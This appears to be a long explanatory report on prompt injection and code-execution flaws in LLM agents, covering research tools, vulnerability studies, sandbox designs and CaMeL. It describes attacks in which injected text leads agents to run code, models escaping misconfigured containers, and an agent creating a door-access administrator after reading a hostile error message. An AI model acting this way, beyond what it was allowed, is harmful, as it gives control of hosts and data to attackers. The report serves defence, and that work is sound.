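An email assistant is useful because it reads messages from strangers, has access to the user's sensitive data and sends replies, and these three abilities make up the trifecta. Meta suggests making such an assistant acceptable by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, removing its access to sensitive data, or having a person approve each message to anyone who isn't a trusted recipient. Each of these makes the assistant less convenient.

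The agents in Meta's other examples are restricted too. A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details has to ask before it makes a booking. A research assistant that browses freely can't use websites where the user is logged in. An agent that writes and runs code on a company's internal systems can read only material from approved authors, which would rule out most public documentation and bug reports unless someone had reviewed them first. Meta acknowledges that the rule will be hard to apply to some agents, such as those that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

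The weakest part of the rule is probably its reliance on human approval. Willison describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid developers worked with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the command in an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. If people behave the same way elsewhere, asking the user first would have stopped few of the attacks in the table.

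In the same test, Claude Code's auto mode, where software decides whether to allow each action, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also commissioned a test of indirect prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models running in auto mode. These are Anthropic's own figures, published as it made auto mode the default on most plans. Still, the injection result is much better than older evidence would suggest. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere defeated 12 published defences against hostile prompts, most of them in over 90% of attempts.

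Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent tests. One remaining worry is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second package, which contains the attack, before running the tests. Programmers follow instructions like these every day, so it would be hard for an automatic check to distinguish a malicious package from a legitimate one. LayerX's calendar entry similarly contained a harmless-looking instruction to download and build some code.

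### What automated analysis can find

Flow analysis only issues warnings, so its value depends on how people respond to them. A rule banning every path from untrusted text to running code would ban most programming agents, since they read public documentation and then run tests. If the developer accepts those paths as necessary, the software will keep reporting them, and people may start to ignore its warnings, just as they ignore approval requests.

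Which paths the software looks for also matters. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as one that starts with an attacker's instructions, reaches sensitive data and ends where the data can leave. The attack on Semantic Kernel doesn't fit that definition, because it ends with a file on the host. The scanner covers more than the definition does, since an example published by Snyk includes a warning about a possible "destructive action" as well as a data leak. A tool that copies files to any destination could reasonably trigger that warning.

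Cyata's chain would be harder to detect because the tools' descriptions wouldn't show that Git can run commands from a settings file. A scanner that reads those descriptions would find only a tool that writes files and another that adds them to a repository. Someone would have to add the fact about Git to the scanner, and do the same for other programs that run commands from their settings.

*ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes a method that finds tools whose code contains dangerous operations, then works backwards from them, connecting two tools if the output of one could be the input of the other. This produces many combinations that an agent would have no reason to use, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index with the summary, so a language model removes any sequence that doesn't look like a realistic task.

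That last step makes the results manageable, but it could discard real attacks. For example, reading a calendar and then compiling a program is not a natural sequence, but Claude did it because the calendar entry contained instructions to do so. A tool that looks for attacks should keep sequences that only an attacker would want, at least when they end in running code.

*Toxic flow analysis for AI* (April 2026), from Thoughtworks, a consultancy that rates new technology, called the technique a primary way to find unsafe paths in agents but still placed it in the "Assess" category. That rating seems about right. The analysis is easy enough to run whenever someone adds a tool, and it would probably have caught the calendar case, but developers still have to find out which files and settings their programs execute and keep the model from writing to them.

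## How often the flaw occurs and how researchers find it

Researchers found most of the flaws described so far by examining one product at a time. A few research groups have instead searched many projects at once for outside text that reaches eval(), exec() or a similar function. They found it often enough to show that the problem is widespread, but none of their samples can be used to estimate what share of the agents in use is vulnerable.

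### LLMSmith: tracing calls backwards

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, built an early search tool called LLMSmith. It looks for call chains, in which one function calls another, which calls another, and so on. The dangerous chains begin at a public function that application developers use and end at exec() or eval(). LLMSmith follows them backwards:

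1. It starts from a sink such as exec().
2. It searches the framework's files for the sink's name and works out which functions call it.
3. It repeats the search for each of those functions.
4. It stops when it reaches a public function.

In LangChain, one call chain led back from exec() to create_csv_agent(), which answers questions about a spreadsheet file. A developer couldn't tell from the name that this function can run Python.

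An older tool that tries to map every call in a project had produced nothing for LangChain after 24 hours. LLMSmith took less than five seconds because it opened only the files that mentioned the function it was tracing. It didn't check whether outside text could reach the sink, so the researchers had to check each chain by hand. They confirmed that 44 of the 51 chains, from 11 frameworks, could run arbitrary code.

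The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17, and the researchers received 13 CVEs. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives smaller numbers, 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, because it quotes an earlier version of the work.

Finding a flaw didn't always lead to a fix. The October 2024 paper lists Langflow's validation endpoint, which Horizon3.ai reported again four months later, and Langroid's TableChatAgent, which had no CVE until May 2025.

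The researchers then tried to attack 51 live applications. They found 24 by searching GitHub for code that used one of six vulnerable functions, and 27 through app directories and social media. A model can produce a convincing result for code it never ran, so they first asked each application for answers a model was unlikely to get right without running code, such as a hash (a string of characters calculated from a piece of text). Of the 51 applications, 20 passed this test.

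Researchers broke into 17 applications, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection. Seven of the 16 ran code on request. Attacking another seven required wording that overrode the application's instructions, and the other two required a way around restrictions on the code.

The researchers picked applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so the one-third success rate isn't an estimate for all such applications. Thirteen of the 51 didn't work properly, which lowered the rate. The attacks succeeded on 58% of the applications found through their code but only 11% of the others.

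### AgentFuzz: writing requests that reach the sink

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically varied inputs to see whether any of them causes a fault. Random characters are little use against an agent, because the input has to persuade a model to choose a particular tool. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, adapted the method in a tool called AgentFuzz:

1. AgentFuzz lists the sinks in an agent's code and the functions that lead to them.
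2. A model reads the functions' names and writes a request that should trigger them. If calculator() leads to eval(), the request might ask the agent to calculate `3 * (4 + 5)`.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request, records which functions run and scores how close they came to the sink.
4. It changes the wording if the agent chose the wrong tool, or changes a value if a condition in the code blocked the way.
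5. When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test expression and checks that it arrives intact.

The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents that people could use over the web. AgentFuzz found 34 new flaws in 14 of them, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all were exploitable. The flaws had received at least 23 CVEs by publication. Thirteen were code injection flaws, found in seven agents, and five let an attacker run system commands. Most of the others involved databases or network requests.

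Fourteen of the 34 attacks needed prompt injection to get past the model. The researchers noticed that developers often relied on instructions to the model where a check in the code would have worked. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, instructed its planner to reject risky requests.

The search cost at most about $7 per agent in model fees, so attackers could afford it too.

On the same 20 agents, LLMSmith found ten of the flaws and raised 332 false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair because LLMSmith recognises only three sinks and its creators expected to check its results by hand. But it shows how much work a developer would face after searching for call chains alone.

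AgentFuzz has to run the agent, and it looks only for flaws that a single request can trigger. The researchers reviewed 83 of the calls it had judged safe and found one unsafe call, where the agent stored text from one request and ran it during the next. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among all 828 calls it examined, though an estimate based on one case is unreliable. Its reported detection rate of 97% is less informative because it counts only flaws that AgentFuzz or LLMSmith had found.

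The paper's recommendation that calculators use numexpr's evaluate() instead of eval() is also doubtful, because evaluate() itself calls eval() after filtering the input.

### Taint analysis

Taint analysis follows untrusted data through a program's source code without running the program. This small calculator shows how it works:

```python
question = input("What should I work out? ")
reply = ask_model(question)
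expression = reply.strip()
print(eval(expression))
```

The analysis needs a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, and a list of sinks. Here the source is `ask_model()`, so the analysis marks `reply` as tainted. The third line only removes spaces from the ends of the text, so `expression` is tainted too. The fourth line passes `expression` to `eval()`, which is a sink, so the tool reports a path from line 2 to line 4.

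If the third line were `expression = str(float(reply))`, Python would convert the reply to a number or stop with an error. No function call could reach eval(), so a good tool wouldn't report the path. Programmers call a step like this a sanitiser. Sanitisers are difficult to recognise because a function called clean_input() may not clean anything.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to model output. It starts with 97 known functions for calling a model and 236 sinks. Developers often wrap those functions in their own, so TaintP2X uses a model to look for the wrappers. A model also reviews the resulting paths and discards those with an effective sanitiser or a prompt that no outsider can influence.

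TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws in a test. The researchers then ran it on 4,772 GitHub projects that both called a model and contained a sensitive function. It reported 101 paths in 75 projects, and 74 of those paths led to running code or commands. The most common sinks were exec(), with 31 paths, and eval(), with 19.

The researchers reported 40 problems to developers, who confirmed seven and fixed five. The other 33 may still be real, since maintainers of small projects may not reply. But in their own review, the researchers judged 36 of 114 warnings to be false, so a developer can expect to dismiss about one in three.

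TaintP2X works only on Python and can lose track of data when a program chooses which module to load or function to call at runtime. AgentFuzz can avoid some of these problems because it monitors the agent as it runs. A developer could reasonably use taint analysis on every code change and save fuzzing for releases, since fuzzing needs a working agent and takes longer.

### Why the studies' rates differ so much

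| Study | Projects examined | Projects with a reported flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Deng and colleagues (LLMSmith) | 51 live applications, chosen as likely targets | 17 (33%) |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues (AgentFuzz) | 20 popular agents with web access | 14 (70%), including 7 (35%) with code injection |
| He and colleagues (TaintP2X) | 4,772 projects with a model call and a sensitive function | 75 (1.6%) |

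Much of the gap comes from differences between the samples. The 20 agents in the AgentFuzz study were large programs with many tools, so each had many places where a flaw could occur. Many of the 4,772 projects may call a model in one place and open a file in another, with no connection between the two. TaintP2X also misses some flaws, so 1.6% is probably too low even for its sample.

### LiLCVE: which flaws need a model?

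Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 public vulnerability records for 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Five security researchers read the records and kept 116, which form the LiLCVE dataset.

The researchers divided these 116 cases by whether the attack depends on something the model does. It does in 41 of them, including LangChain's LLMMathChain, where the model writes the code that runs, and vLLM's tool-call parser. The other 75 are ordinary flaws in software built around models, such as a web request that can read the wrong file.

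By this test, Flowise's settings string and Langflow's validation endpoint would be ordinary flaws, because an attacker can send code to them directly. Attackers have exploited both, so anyone who studies only the flaws that require a model to exploit will miss some of the most urgent ones.

Of the 41 flaws that need a model, 20 (49%) involve running code or expressions that the model wrote. The share that can lead to code execution is probably higher, because the dataset groups parsing flaws separately, and vLLM's flaw seems to belong in that group. Just over half of the 41 are rated critical.

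The researchers also tested how well models could repair the flaws. They combined five repair programs with four models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A repair counted only if it blocked several versions of the attack and kept the software's normal features working. On average, the combinations repaired 26% of the flaws that need a model and 37% of the ordinary ones.

Flaws in how agents run generated code were easier to repair than most others. Their average repair rate was about 34%, and the best combination repaired 15 of the 20. Ma and colleagues suggest that a call to exec() or eval() gives the repair program an obvious place to start.

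Many failed repairs still allowed part of the attack, and others blocked it by breaking a legitimate feature. In one case, a model was supposed to stop LlamaIndex from running a database command that can create files. It banned the word "attach", which also blocked harmless searches containing that word. LlamaIndex's developers had instead configured the database to reject the command.

Current models would probably do better than the four tested. But the official fixes were public, so some of the models' training data may have included them. The tests also replayed predetermined malicious model outputs, so they measured whether the software handled those outputs safely, not how easily an attacker could get a model to produce them.

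### Templates and system commands

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines how older kinds of web vulnerability appear in applications that use models. It leaves out direct code injection because earlier work covers it, but two of the flaws it describes can also lead to code execution.

The flaw can also occur in templates, which programs use to fill in standard text. In Jinja2, a Python template library, `Dear {{ name }}` inserts a name, and `{{ 17 * 23 }}` produces 391 because Jinja2 evaluates whatever is between the braces. An application can safely insert a model's reply as the value of `name`. If it uses the reply as the template itself, Jinja2 will evaluate any expressions in the reply, and these can use introspection to reach the operating system. AgentFuzz found two template flaws in AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent, that a developer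 searching only for eval() and exec() would have missed.

The other is command injection, in which a tool inserts the model's text into a system command, much as Semantic Kernel inserted a city name into a line of Python.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also built a test application and tried five attacks on it with seven models. Some models were much easier to manipulate than others, although the application's flaw was the same. The attacks made the server send network requests and didn't run code, so their success rates don't apply to remote code execution. The study still illustrates why a test with one model that resists the attacks can't show that an application is safe.

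They argue that the model usually passes an attack to an existing flaw rather than creating a new one. This fits the most successful repairs, which changed the code around the sink. But Ma and colleagues have good reason to separate the two groups, because a tool that doesn't track model output will miss the path to that sink.

### How the flaw is classified

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues the kinds of mistakes that cause vulnerabilities. CWE-95, eval injection, covers programs that pass outside text to a function like eval() without making it safe. It is a narrower form of CWE-94, code injection. He and colleagues mention a newer category, CWE-1426, which covers software that fails to check the output of generative AI.

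OWASP's list of the main risks for agents includes "Unexpected Code Execution", a category defined more by the result than by the mistake that causes it. The flaw in PraisonAI's calculator fits both this category and CWE-95. A forged LangGraph checkpoint fits only OWASP's category, because loading it runs code without calling eval().

These overlaps make it hard to count cases by category, especially when an advisory files an eval() flaw under something else, as vLLM's did.

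### Why counting CVEs doesn't count vulnerable agents

CVEs are issued for both widely used software and software that almost nobody uses. LLMSmith's findings led to CVEs for LangChain, which had about 82,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, and for pandas-llm, which had 18.

CVE identifiers don't match flaws one to one either. Three vulnerable LangChain functions share CVE-2023-39659, while the exec() call in Langflow's validator has several CVEs. Many flaws have no CVE, because a company that writes a calculator for its own agent has no reason to publish one when it fixes a flaw in it. LlamaIndex exempted its experimental package from CVEs.

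A long list of CVEs may also mean that many people were looking for flaws. n8n's list grew quickly while several researchers were attacking the same filter, and a product nobody had examined would have no CVEs.

Even the number of installations wouldn't show how many agents are vulnerable, because an agent may have a vulnerable package without using the vulnerable function, or may use it where untrusted text can't reach it. Sysdig's honeypots don't show this either, because they recorded how quickly attackers acted. For an estimate, researchers would need a random sample of agents in use, with their versions, settings and tools, and permission to test them. Scanning the internet can't provide this, because a scan misses agents on laptops and company networks and usually can't detect which tools an agent has.

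## Running model-written code on purpose, and how to confine it

Removing eval() is the right fix for software that only needs to read data or compare two strings. It doesn't help when an agent's job is to write and run programs, and there are good reasons to build such agents.

### What code does better than tool calls

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of a manager who asks which of 20 team members went over their travel budget last quarter. With ordinary tool calls, the agent requests each person's expenses separately, and more than 2,000 expense lines enter the model's context. The model then has to add up each person's expenses and compare the total with their limit.

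If the agent can run code, the model writes one script that fetches the expenses, does the sums and prints the names of those who overspent. The model reads only those two or three names. This saves tokens and avoids a separate model reply for every step, and Python is better at sums than the model is. Running the script can also keep private data away from the model, because the expense lines never enter its context.

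Varda and Pai give another reason in *Code Mode*, a September 2025 article from the internet company Cloudflare. They argue that models should be better at writing code than at calling tools, because models have learned from code in millions of real projects but only from contrived examples of tool calls.

None of this matters much for a hotel search that needs one lookup and returns a short answer. Anthropic lists such tasks as poor candidates for code execution.

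### The CodeAct experiments

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested their CodeAct method on 17 models in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. The model writes Python, the agent runs it, and the model sees the result or error message before it writes more.

The researchers first gave the models tasks that needed only one tool call, where loops and variables don't help. Most models did about as well with code as with JSON or a fixed text format, or better, which suggests that familiarity with code helps a little.

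They then wrote 82 harder tasks, in areas such as travel planning and finance, that usually required several calls to several tools. Each model had up to ten turns and no worked examples. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, solved 61 tasks with code, 44 with text and 43 with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns with code. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models.

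Not every model did better with code. Claude Instant solved 32% of the tasks with JSON and 21% with code, and most of the open models solved almost nothing in any format. The researchers had also picked tasks that suit code. Still, the gap for the best model was large, and it was reasonable to guess that later models would write better code.

### What the claimed savings measure

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, reports that token use can fall by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000, when an agent reads only the descriptions of the tools it needs instead of loading them all in advance. The figure comes from an example in which an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into Salesforce, a customer database. Anthropic doesn't describe a benchmark for it.

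Cloudflare reports an even larger reduction, of 99.9%. Carey calculated in *Code Mode* that describing the company's more than 2,500 operations as separate tools would take 1.17 million tokens. Cloudflare instead uses two tools, one for searching the operations and one for running code, whose descriptions take about 1,000 tokens. The reduction covers only the descriptions, as the agent still has to write searches and read the results. It is also measured against a version that wouldn't have fitted in a leading model's context.

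Varda, Pai and Gupta claim a smaller saving of 81% in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*. NHI Mgmt Group's *Cloudflare Code Mode changes MCP efficiency for AI agents* attributes that figure to a batch task with 31 events, citing a blog post by the software company WorkOS. The saving on a simple task was 32%.

The most useful company figure is probably Anthropic's average for complex research tasks, which fell from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or 37%, when the model ran code. Accuracy also rose slightly on the two tests Anthropic reports. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports a 53% cut in token overhead on identical tasks with Red Hat's own software.

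### Tests from 2026

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., 2026) compared tool calls written as code with tool calls written as JSON on 309 tasks from a standard benchmark. Code did as well as JSON or better for 11 of 14 models, with gains of up to 10.6 percentage points. The other three, all from OpenAI, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote a backslash and the letter "n" where their scripts needed a new line.

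The researchers conclude that the results follow model generations. This is only partly convincing, because one of the three failures was GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, while the older GPT-5 did well. The test also used stand-in functions that recorded their arguments without contacting a service, so it measured whether the models wrote correct calls but not whether they finished real work.

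In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) published the analysis plan, then tested three open models on 119 whole tasks each in a simulated company with 42 tools. Writing code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens and raised the success rate by 13 points for Qwen3.8 and 19 points for Nemotron 3 Nano. Gemma 4's small gain could have been due to chance.

Those results depended on giving the model hand-written notes on what each tool returns. Without them, Nemotron's success rate with code fell from 56% to 16%, below the 36% it managed with ordinary tool calls. A developer who switches to code without documenting what the tools return could make an agent worse.

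Programming agents gain less, perhaps because they can already run commands. For *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced all the tools of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with a single tool for running code. Success rates changed by less than three percentage points. Costs fell by 25% and 20% in two of the four settings, but the differences in the other two could have been due to chance.

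*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on tasks from ten MCP servers and found that writing code took fewer tokens and less time than calling tools step by step, with similar quality. Code did worse on some tasks involving three servers, where a script sometimes left out a condition that an agent working step by step could have noticed. *E-Bench* (2026) also found that one block of code could replace a long series of tool calls without losing accuracy.

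Together, the tests support letting agents run code when a task involves many calls or a lot of data, but not giving every agent that ability. The savings would not make up for an attacker taking over a company's server.

### Why the sandbox goes around Python

*Python Security* advises against building a sandbox inside Python because the language has too many ways to reach code. Introspection is one, but even a string can have side effects. When Python reads `'\N{Snowman}'`, it loads a module to look up the character's name. Logging a warning can also run other code.

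Someone building a sandbox inside Python has to know about every feature of this kind and keep up with new ones. n8n's developers missed a change that Python had made to error objects years before.

A sandbox around Python relies on the operating system to enforce its limits. If the operating system denies the Python process access to a file, the code can't open it, whether it tries through a built-in, a class found by introspection or a feature the developer didn't anticipate. The developer only needs to list what the process may use, which for many jobs is very little.

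### What the code shares with the host

Methods of isolation differ mainly in how much the model's code shares with the host. Whatever they share is a possible way out.

| Method | What the code shares with the host | What could let it out |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in the same interpreter | The process, its memory and its objects | Anything the filter misses |
| Purpose-built interpreter | The process, and any objects or functions the host passes in | A bug in the interpreter, or an unsafe function |
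| WebAssembly or JavaScript isolate | Usually the process | A bug in the engine that runs it |
| Container | The operating system's kernel | A kernel bug or a bad setting |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, and the software that divides it up | A bug in that software |

Semantic Kernel's search filter and n8n's old expression engine used the first method, and both failed. Pydantic's Monty is a recent example of a purpose-built interpreter, which can leave out dangerous operations.

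A JavaScript isolate, which n8n now uses for expressions, has its own memory. WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, similarly confines a program to its own memory and the functions the host supplies. According to Varda and colleagues, an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, while a container needs hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes. Cloudflare can therefore create a new isolate for every script and discard it after use. The isolate often runs on the same thread as the program that created it.

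Cloudflare sells this service and has an interest in making containers look slow, but it acknowledges in the article that security bugs are more common in V8, the engine that it and Google's Chrome browser use, than in the software that runs virtual machines. Cloudflare installs V8's security fixes within hours and adds further layers of protection. A developer who runs isolates on a single server and updates it twice a year gets much less protection.

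Containers are the most common choice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A container has its own files and programs but uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single kernel flaw is enough for code to escape. It recommends stronger isolation for agents that run generated code and describes two options. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel, which slows some programs down. Kata Containers gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

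Bad container settings can matter as much as bugs. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test that put models in containers with known weaknesses, including excessive permissions. Capable models found the weaknesses and used them to escape. An attacker who controls an agent may therefore not need to know how to escape the container, because the model can work it out.

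A virtual machine seems the best default for code that strangers can influence. The guide describes a commercial service, E2B, whose small virtual machines start in under 200 milliseconds. That is short compared with the time a model takes to write a script, so speed is no longer a good argument against virtual machines. Isolates make more sense for a company that runs millions of scripts and can keep the engine up to date.

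### smolagents and its local executor

Hugging Face publishes smolagents, a small library for agents that act by writing Python. By default, the agent runs the model's code on the developer's machine. The *smolagents documentation* calls this "inherently risky" and describes a special interpreter, the local executor, meant to reduce the danger.

The local executor turns the model's code into a syntax tree and carries out the operations itself, one by one, instead of passing the code to exec(). For `2 + 3`, it finds an addition with two numbers, evaluates each number and adds them. When it reaches an import, it checks whether the developer has allowed that module. It can block any operation when the code attempts it, which a filter that checks the code in advance can't do.

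But the local executor works with ordinary Python objects, so model-written code can still reach unrestricted Python if the executor allows it to read an unsafe attribute or call an unsafe function.

NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes an escape from the Python executor in smolagents 1.14.0 that used modules and functions the executor allowed. GitLab lists version 1.17.0 as the fix. HiddenLayer had already found the same weakness in LlamaIndex's safe_exec(), which allowed all of pandas.

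OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) lists the severity as 7.6, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) lists it as 9.9. The lower score is based on the assumptions that a user has to take some action and that the damage stays within the vulnerable software. The second assumption is odd for a sandbox escape, which is meant to reach the host, so the higher score seems closer to the truth.

A second escape followed within six weeks. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) credits Nehorai, who later broke n8n's filters, with finding it. The executor didn't fully check the double-underscore attributes used for introspection. This flaw, CVE-2025-9959, affected every version before 1.21.0, so developers who had upgraded to 1.17.0 to fix the first escape were still vulnerable. An attacker needed prompt injection to make the model write the escape code.

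Developers can also weaken the executor by allowing more modules. *Autonomous AI Agents*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, advises against this. If an agent needs a database or the internet, the developer should write a specific tool, with its own limits, for the model's code to call.

Hugging Face describes the local executor as "a first layer of security" and warns that "no solution will be 100% safe". It also offers stronger isolation that takes more setup, and its *Python code executors* calls the choice between these options critical for security. The local executor can stop a model from doing damage by mistake, but two escapes in one summer show that it shouldn't be the only barrier against someone trying to get out.

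Unlike smolagents, Monty gives the code it runs no ordinary Python classes to escape through, because Pydantic wrote it in Rust. Its safety still depends on Monty having no serious bugs and on which functions the developer lets the code call.

### What isolation leaves open

If a developer puts an access key inside a sandbox so that the code can use a service, hostile code can read the key without escaping the sandbox. The developer can prevent this by keeping the key on the host. Cloudflare's developer documentation describes a design in which the model's code receives a function for making requests, and the host then adds the key to each request.

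Varda and Pai say that with this design the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". That may be true, but the code can still use whatever access the key gives. If the request function can delete customer records, hostile code can delete them without seeing the key, so the developer also has to limit what the function can do.

Felendler and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a database that controlled access to doors. A hostile tool returned an error message containing instructions. After reading it, the agent rewrote its script and created an administrator with full access. The script called only permitted functions and never left the sandbox. The researchers argue that this attack works only on agents that write code. That seems too strong, since an agent that doesn't write code also reads error messages and could call the same functions.

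Network access is another risk, because code that can reach any website can send out whatever data it has and download an attacker's program. Many scripts don't need the network, so Cloudflare's sandbox blocks it by default. If a script needs a service, giving it one function for that service is easier to get right than filtering its web traffic, because a filter has to interpret every request.

Files coming out of the sandbox are the easiest risk to miss, as the flaw in Semantic Kernel's file-copying function showed. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the same danger in coding agents, where a program outside the sandbox reads what the agent has written.

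The host should treat everything that comes out of the sandbox as untrusted, because even unpacking a file can be dangerous. *Python Security* warns that an archive, such as a zip or tar file, can contain file names that make the host write outside the intended folder. A very small archive can also expand until it fills the computer's memory.

### One job in a confined setup

Suppose a hotel manager uploads a spreadsheet of 10,000 bookings and asks which month had the highest average price. The setup might work like this:

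1. The host starts a new virtual machine that contains Python and a copy of the spreadsheet. It has no access keys, no network connection and no other customer's files.
2. The host sends the model the question and the column names, "month" and "price".
3. The model writes a script, and the host runs it in the virtual machine with a limit of ten seconds and 512 megabytes of memory.
4. The script prints its answer as JSON, and the host reads no more than 200 characters of it.
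5. The host uses json.loads() to read the answer and checks that it has exactly two fields: a whole number from 1 to 12 and a price between 0 and 10,000.
6. The host deletes the virtual machine and gives the two numbers to the model, which writes a sentence for the manager.

The script could be as simple as this:

```python
import csv, json

prices = {}
with open("bookings.csv") as file:
    for row in csv.DictReader(file):
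        prices.setdefault(int(row["month"]), []).append(float(row["price"]))

averages = {month: sum(p) / len(p) for month, p in prices.items()}
best = max(averages, key=averages.get)
print(json.dumps({"month": best, "average": averages[best]}))
```

Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in a column name, as in HiddenLayer's attack on LlamaIndex, and the model writes hostile code. The code can read the spreadsheet but can't send it anywhere. The host stops the code if it runs for more than ten seconds. The code can't pass a new instruction to the model, because the host accepts only two numbers. It also can't leave anything behind for the next user, which is why *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session.

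A sandbox can't stop the code from returning the wrong month, so a manager would want to check the answer before setting prices for the year. But a wrong answer is a much smaller problem than a stranger running programs on the hotel's server.

### CaMeL and where values come from

The spreadsheet job is easy to confine because the code needs no tools. An assistant that arranges travel is harder to confine because it has to send email, and a sandbox can't check whether a message is going to the right person. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injected instruction can leak private data in a plausible message.

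*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) proposed CaMeL, a system meant to defend against prompt injection. It uses one model to plan and another to read, and runs the plan in an interpreter that tracks where each value came from. If a user asks, "Email my arrival time to the hotel in my booking confirmation," the first model writes the plan from that request, the second extracts the hotel's email address from the confirmation, and the interpreter records that the address came from there.

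1. The planning model sees the request but not the confirmation. It writes a short program that finds the confirmation, gets the hotel's address from it and sends the email.
2. The reading model, which has no tools, reads the confirmation and extracts the address.
3. The interpreter labels that address as coming from the confirmation, and keeps the label if the program copies the address or combines it with other text.
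4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might require the user's approval for any address that came from a document.

If the confirmation contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passport, the program doesn't change, because the planning model never reads the instruction. The attacker might get the reading model to return a different address, but that address would still carry its label, so the policy would apply to it. Unlike a filter that looks for hostile text, this protection doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack.

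CaMeL makes extra model calls and needs someone to write policies for the tools. If the policies require approval too often, people will stop reading the requests, as most of the developers in Anthropic's permission test apparently had. CaMeL also works poorly for some tasks. If a user says "do what this email asks", the planning model can't write the program without reading the email.

*Operationalizing CaMeL*, which considers how companies could use the system, criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python. The language still has features, such as errors, that make it hard to prove where information can go. If a program stops with an error only when a private number is above 100, anyone who sees it stop learns that the number is above 100, even though the program never copied it anywhere.

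The paper recommends a small language designed for security, with simple conditions and loops with a fixed limit. That would make the guarantees easier to prove, but it would lose some of the advantage of using code, because models have been trained on a lot of Python and would have had no training on the new language.

The paper describes CaMeL as an addition to sandboxing, which seems right. CaMeL controls which tool calls a program may make and with what data. If its interpreter had a gap like the ones in smolagents, only a sandbox around it would keep the attacker's code away from the host.
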